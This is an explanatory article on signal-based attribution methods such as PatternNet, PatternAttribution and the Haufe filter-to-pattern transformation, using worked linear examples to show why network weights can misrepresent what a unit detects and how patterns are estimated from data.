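# Signal-based attribution: explaining neural network units with patterns estimated from data

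## What does it mean to show what a unit responds to?

Signal-based attribution is a way to explain artificial neural networks, mostly ones that classify images. It estimates from data which part of an input a unit in a trained network has detected, and draws that part as a picture. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) introduced its two main methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Earlier methods draw their pictures from the unit's learned weights. The signal-based methods are based on the finding that those weights can be a poor guide to what the unit detects, even in a model that only adds up weighted inputs.

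### The parts of a network

A unit takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. If w is the list of weights, the output is y = w·x. Most units also add a constant, the bias, which is equivalent to a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Training sets the weights through small corrections over many labelled examples. In an image classifier, the first layer takes pixel values as inputs, and each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it.

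A stack of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so networks put a nonlinear step between layers. This is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which takes the weighted sum y as input and passes it on unchanged if it is positive or replaces it with zero if it is negative. The ReLU works as a gate that is open for some images and closed for others.

In a dense layer, every unit has a weight for every input. A unit in a convolutional layer has only a small grid of weights, such as three pixels by three, and computes the same weighted sum at each position in the image. The results form another grid, called a channel, and the whole channel counts as a single unit because all its positions share the same weights. Max-pooling steps shrink these grids by keeping the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Kindermans and colleagues ran their experiments on VGG-16, an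 image classifier with five blocks of two or three convolutional layers, each block ending in a max-pooling step, followed by three dense layers. They used images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, cropped them to 224 by 224 pixels, and took their results from the official validation set of 50,000 images.

To train a network, a program computes how the final output would change if each weight changed a little. It does this in a backward pass, which starts at the output and moves toward the input one layer at a time, multiplying by each layer's weights and stopping wherever a ReLU gate was closed. If the program continues down to the pixels, it ends with one number per pixel, and these numbers form a picture. In *iNNvestigate neural networks!*, Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018) present a software library of explanation methods and note that all of them run backward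 from output to input. The methods differ in what they multiply by at each layer and in how they treat the gates.

Covariance measures whether two quantities move together. It is the average, over many examples, of the product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if they have no linear relation. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance.

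### Three questions about one photograph

Suppose someone trains a single unit to detect a white cat on a dark cushion in photographs of the same living room. A lamp in the room is sometimes bright and sometimes dim, whether or not the cat is there. Lighting is a realistic complication, and Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, give it as an example of background content that has no direct link to the object but still helps a model, which can use it to correct for brightness. To keep the arithmetic simple, the unit has only two inputs, the brightness of a patch of cushion and the brightness of a patch of wall. The numbers are invented.

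| | Cushion patch | Wall patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness in the photograph | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Part due to the lamp | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Part due to the cat | 0.4 | 0 |
| Weight | 5 | −5 |
| Weight times the cat's part | 2 | 0 |

The output for this photograph is 5 × 0.7 − 5 × 0.3 = 2. With the lamp off, the output would still be 2, because both patches would lose the same brightness.

So what does the unit respond to? There are three defensible answers, which Kindermans and colleagues call function, signal and attribution.

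The function is the operation by which the unit computes y from x. Here the unit adds the cushion and subtracts the wall, so a picture of the function has to include both patches, equally strong and with opposite signs. The standard picture is the saliency map, the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which shows how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For a linear model, the gradient equals the weights and does not depend on the input, as Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. For a deep network, the gradient describes the function only near one image, because another image opens different gates.

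The signal is whatever in the photograph the unit detected. Here, it is the 0.4 of brightness that the cat adds to the cushion patch. The wall contains no signal because it looks the same with or without the cat. DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet all try to show the signal. The first two are older methods that change how the backward pass treats the ReLU gates. Zeiler and Fergus, who invented DeconvNet, described the goal as "showing what input pattern originally caused a given activation".

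Attribution divides the score among the inputs. The last row of the table divides the output of 2 by multiplying each weight by the signal in that patch, which assigns 2 to the cushion and 0 to the wall. PatternAttribution aims to produce this division. Two older attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and the deep Taylor decomposition, also pass the score backward in shares. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes such methods from gradients by completeness, meaning that the contributions should add up, at least approximately, to the output.

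But many different attributions satisfy completeness. Multiplying each weight by the whole brightness of its patch, lamp included, gives 3.5 for the cushion and −1.5 for the wall, which also add up to 2. Signal-based attribution and LRP disagree about whether the wall should get −1.5 or 0, and the answer depends on whether "contribution" means a term in the sum or a share of what the unit detected.

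Kindermans and colleagues draw functions and signals in the original colour channels and attributions as heat maps, and they warn readers to compare methods only within one of these three groups. A crisp signal picture next to a noisy heat map is not evidence that the signal method is better.

Which question matters depends on how the answer will be used. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) contrasts two users of brain recordings. An engineer building a brain-computer interface for paralysed patients needs only a function that extracts a mental state as accurately as possible. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where in the brain the activity originates. If the surgeon read the weights of the engineer's function as a map, they could remove the wrong tissue and leave behind the tissue that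 needed removing.

### Filter, signal, distractor and pattern

The same work on brain recordings supplied most of the vocabulary that Kindermans and colleagues use.

The *filter* is the weight vector w, which extracts the output from the input. Haufe and colleagues say it should amplify the signal of interest and suppress everything else. A single weight can do either or both, and its size alone doesn't show which, but in the living room example the weight on the wall only suppresses.

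The input consists of a *signal*, which carries information about the unit's output, and a *distractor*, which carries none and which the filter has to cancel. In the photograph, the distractor is the 0.3 that the lamp adds to each patch, and the filter cancels it because 5 × 0.3 − 5 × 0.3 = 0.

A distractor can fall on the object as well as the background. The lamp also shines on the cat, so half of the distractor is in the patch that contains the cat. What counts as a distractor also depends on the unit. For a unit that detects whether the lamp is on, the lamp's brightness would be the signal and the cat would be a distractor. Haufe and colleagues use "noise" in this relative sense, to include the activity of all brain processes not under study at the moment.

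Statisticians use a related term, suppressor variable, for a whole input that has no statistical relation to the target but still improves the prediction, as the wall patch does. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because baseline blood pressure depends on age, a model predicts the disease better if it corrects for age.

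The *pattern* is the direction in input space along which the data vary with the output y. It gives how much higher each input is, on average, when y is higher by 1. In the example, the cushion is then brighter by 0.2 and the wall is unchanged, so the pattern is (0.2, 0), while the filter is (5, −5). A unit's pattern is the same for every photograph. Multiplying it by the output for a particular photograph gives the signal in that photograph, here (0.2, 0) × 2 = (0.4, 0). The filter alone does not determine the pattern, so the pattern has to be estimated from data.

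### From brain recordings to image classifiers

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues studied decoders, models that infer a mental state from recordings such as an electroencephalogram. They showed that a good decoder may put large weights on a channel that contains no trace of the relevant brain process. A channel that records only the heartbeat, for instance, allows the decoder to subtract the heartbeat from another channel. For linear decoders, they gave a formula that converts filters into patterns. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues extended the argument to neural networks in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016). They found it striking that explanations of neural networks relied mainly on the gradient, which neuroimaging researchers considered unsuitable for interpretation. In this short workshop paper, they tested a learned direction on a handwritten-digit network with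 one hidden layer of 200 units, and called for work on larger networks. Kindermans and colleagues introduced PatternNet and PatternAttribution in a 2017 preprint, with experiments on VGG-16, and presented them at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018. The library by Alber and colleagues provided the first reference implementation that same year.

Kindermans and colleagues start their 2017 preprint from the premise that explanation methods "should work reliably in the limit of simplicity, the linear models". A linear model is a neural network with no gates, and the simplest one is a single unit. Researchers can construct the data for such a model by hand, so they know which part is signal and which is distractor, and they can work out on paper what each explanation method will return. A method that returns the wrong answer there is hard to trust on a network with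 millions of parameters, where nobody knows the right answer. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and LRP all fail this test.

The demand is hard to fault, but the verdict is more open to dispute because it assumes that an explanation should answer one particular question. The gradient of a linear unit is w, which describes the function exactly. DeconvNet also returns w for a linear model, and it counts as a failure because its inventors promised that it would show the signal. LRP is harder to call a failure, because Kindermans and colleagues had themselves proved in the workshop paper that, for networks with ReLU and max-pooling, the basic LRP rule validly decomposes what the network computes. They objected that the rule treats the data as free of distractors. Someone who thinks the wall in the photograph really did contribute −1.5 would not count that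 as a failure.

In an April 2026 version of *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues still use two-variable linear examples to argue against many popular attribution methods. They hold that a method should give an input non-zero importance only if the input is statistically associated with the target, the quantity that the model learns to predict. A hidden unit has no such external target, so its signal is defined by its own output. A pattern can therefore describe a unit accurately even when the unit has learned something useless.

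Passing the linear test also doesn't show that a method is right about a deep network, where thousands of units feed into one another and the gates open and close from image to image. Kindermans and colleagues offer an intuition for why the analysis should carry over. Each layer of a classifier adds invariances, meaning that its outputs change less when something irrelevant in the image changes. Cancelling a distractor is one way to add an invariance, so units deep inside a network plausibly have distractors to cancel. Finding out how much of their weights goes into doing so requires measurements on trained networks.

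## Why do a unit's weights not show the signal it detects?

Kindermans and colleagues reduce the living room problem to an artificial data set in which they choose the signal and the distractor themselves. Every data point has two inputs:

x = (1, 0) y + (1, 1) e

Here y is the quantity that the unit should detect, and e is the strength of a distractor unrelated to y. The first input equals y + e and the second equals e, just as the cushion showed the cat plus the lamp and the wall showed only the lamp. Let y be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, with variance 1/3, and let e have mean 0 and variance 1, so the distractor's variance is three times the signal's.

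The filter (1, −1) subtracts the second input from the first, so the output is (y + e) − e = y for any value of the distractor e. If y = 0.6 and e = 0.5, the inputs are 1.1 and 0.5, and their difference is 0.6. If e = −2, the inputs are −1.4 and −2, and the difference is still 0.6.

The unit couldn't do this without the second input. The first input has a correlation of only 0.5 with y, where correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The second input has a correlation of 0 with y, but including it raises the correlation from 0.5 to 1. Such an input is called a suppressor variable.

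The pattern comes from the covariance of each input with the output. The first input, y + e, has a covariance of 1/3 with the output y, because e is independent of y. The second input has a covariance of 0. Dividing both by the variance of the output, 1/3, gives (1, 0), the direction along which y entered the data.

Haufe and colleagues point out that the two nonzero weights in the filter show only that the signal is present in at least one of the two inputs. The weights are not a sign of bad training either. Fitting a linear model by least squares is a convex problem, so training converges to the solution one can work out on paper.

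### Turning the distractor

The filter's dot product with the signal direction must be 1, so that the output rises by 1 when y does, and its dot product with the distractor direction must be 0. When the signal direction is (1, 0), the first condition sets the first weight to 1. The second weight then depends only on the distractor direction.

| Direction of the distractor | Filter | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
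| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 2) | (1, −1/2) | (1, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The signal and the pattern are the same in all four rows, but the second weight is negative, positive or zero depending on a part of the data that the unit filters out.

The third row shows that a cancelling weight doesn't always have a minus sign. *Shared and unique brain network features*, an analysis of the ABCD study of adolescent brain development, gives a realistic example. Suppose that a model predicts a person's cognitive ability from the strength of two brain connections. Because the person moved in the scanner, the first measurement equals ability minus head motion, and the second equals head motion alone. The perfect model adds the two with a weight of 1 on each, although the second connection is irrelevant to ability.

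Different signals can also lead to the same filter when the distractor is fixed. With the distractor along (1, 1), signals along (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2) all give the filter (1, −1), because 1 − 0, 2 − 1 and 3 − 2 all equal 1. In the first case the second input contains no signal, and in the third it contains two thirds as much as the first input. A method that uses only the weights cannot distinguish these cases.

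In their workshop paper, Kindermans and colleagues state the conditions for any number of inputs and distractors. Infinitely many filters satisfy the first condition, but the filter must also be orthogonal to every distractor pattern (two directions are orthogonal if their product, written w·a above, is zero). With 100 inputs and 99 independent distractors, the distractors determine the filter's direction, and the signal determines only the filter's length and sign.

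### From the filter back to the pattern

When there are as many independent distractors as inputs, no filter can cancel all of them, and the best one is a compromise. Least squares defines "best" as the smallest average squared difference between y and w·x. Assume that all means are zero, which a bias can take care of. Increasing the weight on input i slightly changes the average squared error in proportion to −2 times the covariance between that input and the remaining error, y − w·x. At the minimum this has to be zero for every input, which gives

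cov[x] w = cov[x, y]

where cov[x] is the covariance matrix, a square table that lists the covariance of every input with every other input and has their variances on the diagonal. The right-hand side is the pattern a multiplied by var[y]. Solving for the filter gives

w = cov[x]⁻¹ a var[y]

So the best linear filter is proportional to the inverse covariance matrix times the pattern, and multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix recovers the pattern up to scale. In the first example, the covariance matrix has rows (4/3, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by the filter (1, −1) gives 4/3 − 1 = 1/3 for the first input and 1 − 1 = 0 for the second. Dividing by the output's variance of 1/3 gives back the pattern (1, 0).

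This return step works even for a filter that is far from the best. The covariance between the inputs and an output w·x equals cov[x] w for any w at all, so cov[x] w / var[w·x] is always the pattern of the output that the unit actually has. This is the version to use for a hidden unit, which has no outside target. (A ReLU unit raises a further difficulty, because its positive and negative outputs may need different patterns.)

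Haufe and colleagues give an example in which cancellation is only partial. A classifier has to distinguish two experimental conditions using two channels of a brain recording. The conditions differ by 3 in the first channel and not at all in the second. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in the first channel and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30, so the second channel tends to be low when noise pushes the first up. The best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so it puts twice as much weight on the channel that carries no information about the condition. Adding twice the second channel to the first reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and leaves the difference of 3 intact. The correlation with the condition was 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second and 0.92 for the combination. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix gives a pattern proportional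 to (1, 0).

### Forward and backward models

Haufe and colleagues distinguish filters from patterns using two kinds of model. A forward, or generative, model describes how hidden factors produce the data: x = As + ε, where s lists the factors and ε is noise. Each column of the matrix A is the pattern of one factor and shows where that factor appears in the data. A backward, or discriminative, model estimates the factors from the data: ŝ = Wᵀx. Each column of W is a filter and shows how to extract a factor.

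*Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* (Crosse, Zuk and colleagues, 2021) describes the same choice for researchers who record an electroencephalogram while people listen to a story. A forward model predicts the recording at each electrode from features of the speech, and its weights have a biological interpretation. A backward model reconstructs the speech from all electrodes at once. It can ignore irrelevant electrodes and combine the rest, but its weights aren't interpretable in the same way.

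A backward model has a matching forward model, and the formula that connects the two covers any number of outputs. Haufe and colleagues look for a matrix A such that x = Aŝ + ε, with ε uncorrelated with the outputs, so that the patterns account for everything in the data that varies linearly with the outputs. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ removes ε and leaves cov[x, ŝ] = A cov[ŝ]. Because ŝ = Wᵀx, the left-hand side equals cov[x] W, and therefore

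A = cov[x] W cov[ŝ]⁻¹

This solution is unique if no output is a weighted sum of the others. The last factor matters when outputs are correlated, because without it each pattern would contain pieces of the others. With a single output, this factor simply divides by the output's variance.

To apply the formula to the two-input example, we can add a second unit that extracts the distractor e. Its filter is (0, 1), because the second input equals e. The formula gives the pattern (1, 0) for the first unit and (1, 1) for the second, which are the two directions that generated the data. Reading the second unit's weights as its pattern would lead to the opposite mistake from the first unit's, because its weight on the first input is zero even though that input contains as much of e as the second input does.

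Inverting the filters directly avoids the need for the covariance matrix if there are as many outputs as inputs. But for a single filter w, the usual generalised inverse is w / (w·w), which only rescales the filter. For (1, −1) it is (0.5, −0.5), so the second input again appears to contain signal.

The formula has two limitations. If the backward model extracts a factor badly, its output contains leftover noise, and the pattern will include the channels where that noise appears. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. A pattern also can't separate processes that occur together. If the cat entered the living room only when the lamp was on, the wall would be brighter whenever the output was high, and the pattern would include the wall. Haufe and colleagues consider this correct because the wall would be statistically related to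 the cat, but they concede that data analysis alone can't establish why the two are related.

### When the weights are a good picture

A filter points in the same direction as its pattern if multiplying the pattern by the covariance matrix changes only its length. This holds in the last row of the table above, where the distractor along (0, 1) is orthogonal to the signal, so the filter can cancel it without changing direction. It also holds for isotropic noise, which has the same variance in every input and no correlation between inputs. The unit can't use one input to remove the noise in another, so it can only average the noise out, which it does best by weighting each input by the amount of signal it contains.

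Haufe and colleagues state a narrower condition, that one can interpret filter weights directly only if the inputs are uncorrelated. For a single output, this is too strict in one respect, because a signal that appears equally in two inputs with isotropic noise makes them correlated but still gives them equal weights. It is also slightly too loose, because when uncorrelated inputs have unequal variances, the filter and pattern have zeros for the same inputs but differ in the relative sizes of their other entries.

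Real data usually contain both structured distractors and unstructured noise, so the best filter lies between one that cancels the distractor completely and one that matches the signal. Adding isotropic noise of variance n to the two-input example makes the best filter proportional to (1 + n, −1). This is (1, −1) without noise, and proportional to (1, −1/2) for n = 1 and (1, −0.1) for n = 9. The weights are therefore more misleading when the distractor is stronger relative to the unstructured noise.

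Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, usually to avoid overfitting a small data set, has the same effect. The most common version, L2 regularisation, adds a constant times the sum of the squared weights to the error. In the least squares solution, this adds the constant to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, just as isotropic noise would. Kindermans and colleagues explain the effect geometrically: the shortest filter whose dot product with the signal direction is 1 points along that direction, so penalising length pulls the filter toward it.

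But the filter then cancels less of the distractor. In the example without added noise, a penalty of 1 turns the filter toward (1, −1/2), and the output becomes proportional to y + e/2, which still contains half of the distractor. The pattern of this output is proportional to (1, 0.6), because the output varies with the second input. Regularisation has therefore moved the weights closer to the true signal direction but the transformed weights further from it.

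L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights and sets many of them to zero, carries a different risk. A sparse filter can extract a factor that is present in many inputs, as the filter (0, 1) did with the distractor, so a map with a few bright spots can mislead even though it looks easy to interpret.

Haufe and colleagues measured these effects in a simulation with 64 channels arranged in an eight-by-eight grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 samples each, trained classifiers on them, and correlated both the classifier weights (the filters) and the estimated patterns with the true signal pattern. The correlations for the filters were 0.44 without regularisation, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2. Those for the patterns were all between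 0.96 and 0.99, as were those for the covariance of each channel with the class label, which requires no classifier. Regularisation improved the filters in this simulation without visibly harming the patterns, because it was mild enough or the data were plentiful enough.

A simulation built on a linear forward model favours a method derived from one, but Haufe and colleagues also tested real data, which gave good evidence that the patterns describe something physical. The data were five minutes of recordings from a person sitting in a car with closed eyes. Electrical currents spread through the head in a known, linear way, so the trace of a brain source should look like the field of a small current at one location. The patterns of the five strongest alpha-rhythm components matched such a field with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, while the corresponding filters matched it with correlations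 of only 0.27 to 0.56.

### The transformation in current brain research

Researchers now apply the formula routinely, often under the name "Haufe transformation". In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) recorded magnetic brain activity from 28 adults who chose among three pictures with different chances of a reward. Occasionally a new picture replaced a familiar one, and participants had to decide whether to try it. Yadav and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the activity at each moment to distinguish exploratory choices from safe ones, then transformed its weights to compare brain regions. They kept only the absolute values, reasoning that class labels, regularisation and correlations between sources can influence the signs. This is cautious, but it discards the direction of the effect, which Haufe and colleagues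 say can be read from a pattern.

Giubergia, Mascheretti and colleagues (2026), in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, used the single-output version to find the brain connections that distinguish children with dyslexia from typical readers. They scanned 77 participants during two visual tasks and processed each recording both with and without removing the activity that the task evoked. The transformed weights of the connections shared by both versions of the data correlated at 0.98 for one task and 1.00 for the other. A high correlation is not very surprising, since both versions start from the same recordings.

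A harder test of repeatability is to compare results from different people. In *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict self-reported ethnicity or race from brain connectivity in two separate groups, 822 adults and 472 people aged 6 to 21. The maps of transformed weights correlated at 0.73 between the groups. Neither Han and colleagues nor Giubergia and colleagues report the corresponding figure for raw weights, so their results show that transformed weights can be repeatable, but not that the transformation made them repeatable.

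Some researchers nevertheless use the transformation partly to make weights more reliable. *Neuroanatomy Reflects Individual Variability in Impulsivity in Youth* cites earlier work for the view that it makes weights both more reliable and easier to interpret. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, the patterns varied much less between data sets than the filters did, which supports this view.

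Li, Segel and colleagues (2024), however, directly compared the two in *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* and found that raw weights gave more repeatable results than transformed weights. They predicted the age of 965 adults from 55,278 brain connections, using scans of the same people on two days. For each day, they listed the pairs of brain networks that contained unusually many strong weights. They then compared the two lists using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the lists are identical. Agreement was 0.807 for the raw weights, 0.643 for the transformed weights and 0.761 for the plain correlation of each connection with age. These figures describe thresholded lists of network pairs, not the weights themselves, but they are evidence against a general claim that transformed weights are more repeatable.

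In the linear theory, a filter changes when the distractors change, which may explain why the two results differ. Haufe and colleagues gave each simulated data set a different random noise covariance, which made the filters vary. Li and colleagues scanned the same people twice with the same procedure, so the distractors probably changed little and the filters could stay similar.

Repeatability is a poor guide to whether a map shows the signal. Li and colleagues found that the raw weights were repeatable, but these weights highlighted different networks from those that the transformed weights and the plain correlations both highlighted. When they shuffled the participants' ages at random, which left nothing to predict, strong raw and transformed weights still appeared in the same groups of connections from one shuffle to the next. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, every filter put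 large weights on the upper right corner of the grid, which contained only the distractor, and those weights were stable enough across the 100 data sets to be statistically significant.

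## How is the signal direction estimated from data?

A signal has to meet two conditions. The filter must extract the whole output from it, so w·s = y, and the filter must cancel the rest of the input, so w·d = 0. These conditions don't determine the signal. In the living room photograph the input was (0.7, 0.3), the filter was (5, −5) and the output was 2, and all of the following splits are possible:

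| Candidate signal | Remaining distractor |
| --- | --- |
| (0.4, 0) | (0.3, 0.3) |
| (0, −0.4) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| (0.2, −0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0, 0) |

The filter returns 2 for every candidate in the left column and 0 for everything in the right column. Kindermans and colleagues point out that any direction u with w·u ≠ 0 can be rescaled to u y / (w·u), which meets both conditions. A three-by-three convolutional unit applied to a colour image has 27 inputs, so the single equation w·s = y leaves 26 degrees of freedom.

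Finding the right split between signal and distractor takes a collection of photographs, not just one. The distractor should carry no information about the output, so it shouldn't rise or fall with the output across the collection. The second row of the table fails this test because it puts the whole signal in the wall. That makes the distractor equal to the full brightness of the cushion, and the cushion is brighter whenever the cat is on it.

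### Measuring what the estimate leaves behind

A signal estimator is a function S(x) that guesses the signal part of an input for one unit. Whatever it leaves over, x − S(x), is the residual, and it serves as the estimate of the distractor. Kindermans and colleagues score an estimator by how well someone could still work out the output from the residual:

ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x)))

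Here v is any list of weights on the residual, which defines a linear readout. ρ is 1 if no readout correlates with the output, and 0 if some readout correlates perfectly with it. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the best v can be found by ordinary least squares regression from the residual to the output.

In the two-input example, with x = (1, 0) y + (1, 1) e and a distractor variance of 1, the correct direction (1, 0) leaves a residual of (e, e), which is unrelated to y, so ρ = 1. The direction (0.5, −0.5), which is the filter rescaled, leaves e + y/2 in both inputs. This residual has a correlation of 0.28 with y, so ρ = 0.72. The direction (0, −1) leaves e + y in both inputs, which gives ρ = 0.5.

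But a high ρ is limited evidence that an estimator is good, because ρ penalises leaving out signal but not including distractor. The estimator S(x) = x, which treats the whole input as signal, gets a perfect score because its residual is always zero and so can't correlate with the output. ρ is therefore useful only for choosing among estimators that are already restricted in another way, for example to a fixed direction multiplied by the output. It also tests only linear readouts, so an estimator could get a perfect score even if its residual determined the output through a nonlinear relation.

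A small scaling error can also make ρ misleading. If the estimated direction is (1.01, 0) instead of (1, 0), applying the readout (−1, 1) to the residual gives exactly 0.01y. This is tiny but perfectly correlated with y, so ρ drops from 1 to 0. So ρ is informative only if w·S(x) = y holds exactly, which all the formulas below guarantee.

### One pattern for a linear unit

To derive an estimator, Kindermans and colleagues demand that the correlation in ρ be zero for every readout v. This is the case if no input of the residual covaries with the output, so cov[x − S(x), y] = 0, or

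cov[x, y] = cov[S(x), y]

Many functions S satisfy this equation, including S(x) = x. For a unit without a gate, Kindermans and colleagues assume that the signal depends linearly on the output, S(x) = a y. Substituting this gives cov[x, y] = a var[y], and so

a = cov[x, y] / var[y]

This is the pattern that Haufe and colleagues derived from a forward model. It automatically has the right length, because w·cov[x, y] is the covariance of w·x with y, which is var[y], so w·a = 1.

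The same formula is the slope of a regression in which y predicts each input separately. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) estimated their directions this way in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation*. Their formula as written averages products without subtracting the means, so it matches the covariance version only if the means are zero. The two versions usually differ in a hidden layer, where the inputs come out of ReLUs and are never negative.

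The regression view is also useful when data are scarce. Haufe and colleagues note that the regression can include a penalty on the pattern itself, such as an L1 penalty if the signal probably appears in only a few inputs. In their simulation, the penalised patterns were slightly more accurate than the plain ones when there were fewer samples, but slightly less accurate otherwise.

### Two patterns for a ReLU unit

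During training, a ReLU unit's weights have to cancel the distractor precisely only for inputs that produce a positive output. For the others any negative number will do, since the gate erases it. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that one can't assume the same signal and distractor for both groups. They describe active inputs, those with y > 0, as s₊ + d₊ and the rest as s₋ + d₋, and use one pattern for each:

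S(x) = a₊ y if y > 0, and a₋ y otherwise

The estimator includes a₋, even though the gate discards negative outputs, because setting S(x) to zero for inactive inputs would leave the whole input in the residual. A readout could then detect from the residual whether the unit had fired.

To find the two patterns, we can split the covariance into its active and inactive parts. Let π₊ be the share of active inputs, E₊ an average over active inputs, E₋ an average over inactive inputs, and E an average over all of them. Covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, so

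cov[x, y] = π₊ (E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y]) + (1 − π₊) (E₋[xy] − E₋[x] E[y])

The covariance of the signal with y splits in the same way, with s in place of x. The earlier demand was only that the two totals be equal. Kindermans and colleagues require more, that the active parts match each other and the inactive parts match each other. With s = a₊ y, the active parts give

E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y] = a₊ (E₊[y²] − E₊[y] E[y])

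and dividing by the bracket on the right gives

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y]) / (E₊[y²] − E₊[y] E[y])

The formula for a₋ is the same with E₋ in place of E₊. In both formulas, the denominator is the dot product of the filter w with the numerator, so w·a₊ = w·a₋ = 1.

Haufe and colleagues expected an exact formula for nonlinear models to exist "only in very special cases" and suggested fitting a regression otherwise. A ReLU unit is one such case because it is linear on each side of its threshold.

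### Eight inputs by hand

Take a unit with the filter (1, −1) and eight inputs, four on each side of the gate.

| Active input x | y | xy | Inactive input x | y | xy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | −1 | (−1, −2) |
| (0, −1) | 1 | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) |
| (3, 1) | 2 | (6, 2) | (1, 3) | −2 | (−2, −6) |
| (1, −1) | 2 | (2, −2) | (−1, 1) | −2 | (2, −2) |

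The outputs average to zero, so the terms with E[y] are zero and each pattern is the average of xy divided by the average of y². The average of y² is 2.5 in both halves of the table.

For the active inputs, xy averages (2.5, 0), so a₊ = (1, 0). For the inactive inputs, xy averages (0, −2.5), so a₋ = (0, −1). Over all eight inputs, xy averages (1.25, −1.25), so the single pattern is (0.5, −0.5).

The two-component answer describes how these data were generated. Every active input equals (1, 0) y plus either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and every inactive input equals (0, −1) y plus one of the same two distractors. In the living room, a cat on the cushion makes the output positive and a white coat hanging on the wall makes it negative, while the lamp brightens or dims both patches. The single pattern averages the cat and coat directions into one, which equals the filter divided by w·w = 2 and so adds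 no information beyond the weights.

Yet ρ doesn't distinguish the two estimators here, because both score a perfect 1. The single pattern always scores 1 on the data used to fit it, with or without a gate, because its formula is derived from that requirement. On the active inputs alone, the single pattern's residual still has a correlation of 0.24 with the output, while the two-component estimator's residual has a correlation of 0. Kindermans and colleagues report that a single pattern worked well in the convolutional layers of VGG-16 but left considerable correlation in the dense ones. When y is the output before the ReLU, the formula leaves no correlation on the fitting data, so the correlation they report must have another source, such as the change to new images or the numerical fitting.

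The formula for a₊ also has the weakness that adding a constant to the inputs can change its result, which doesn't happen with the single pattern. If we add 1 to both numbers in every input of the table, the outputs stay the same, because the filter subtracts one number from the other. The single pattern stays at (0.5, −0.5), but a₊ changes from (1, 0) to (1.6, 0.6). This happens because the formula subtracts the average output over all inputs, E[y], instead of the average over active inputs. Active outputs are higher than E[y], so part of any constant background ends up in the pattern.

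Kindermans and colleagues claim that the two-component estimator reduces to the linear one when the relation between input and output is linear. In the two-input example, this is true if the distractor averages zero, but if it averages 1, a₊ is (2.5, 1.5) while the linear pattern is still (1, 0). Replacing E[y] with E₊[y] would remove this discrepancy and make a₊ the ordinary regression slope among active inputs. But any difference between the average active and the average inactive input could then stay in the residual and show whether the unit fired.

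### Estimating patterns for a whole network

The formulas use only averages of x, y and xy, so a program can compute them by running images through the trained network and updating the averages, without changing any weights. Giubergia and colleagues instead used the covariance matrix, which has an entry for every pair of inputs, whereas there is only one running average of xy per weight.

TimeXAIgroup's *Source code for signxai.tf_signxai.methods_impl.innvestigate.tools.pattern* reproduces the pattern code of the library by Alber and colleagues. For a₊, the code averages x and xy only over the inputs that open the ReLU gate, but it averages y over all inputs, as the formula requires. It leaves the bias out of y, which doesn't change the covariance because the bias is constant, although the bias still affects which inputs open the gate. It then divides each covariance vector by its dot product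 with the filter, so that w·a = 1. The code goes through the data only once, because further passes would refine nothing, and stops with an error if a user asks for more.

In a convolutional layer, each filter position supplies one example, which pairs the patch under the filter, taken from the image or the previous layer, with the output at that position. A single 224 by 224 pixel image therefore gives a first-layer unit of VGG-16 about 50,000 examples, though neighbouring patches overlap and are far from independent. A dense unit gets only one example per image and has many more inputs, so its pattern is harder to estimate.

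Kindermans and colleagues estimated all patterns for VGG-16 from half of the ImageNet training images. This took three to four hours on four graphics processors (GPUs), compared with several days to train the network. A year later, Alber and colleagues reported that the estimation took less than an hour on one GPU for data sets of that size. Once the patterns have been estimated, explaining an image takes about as much computation as one backward pass.

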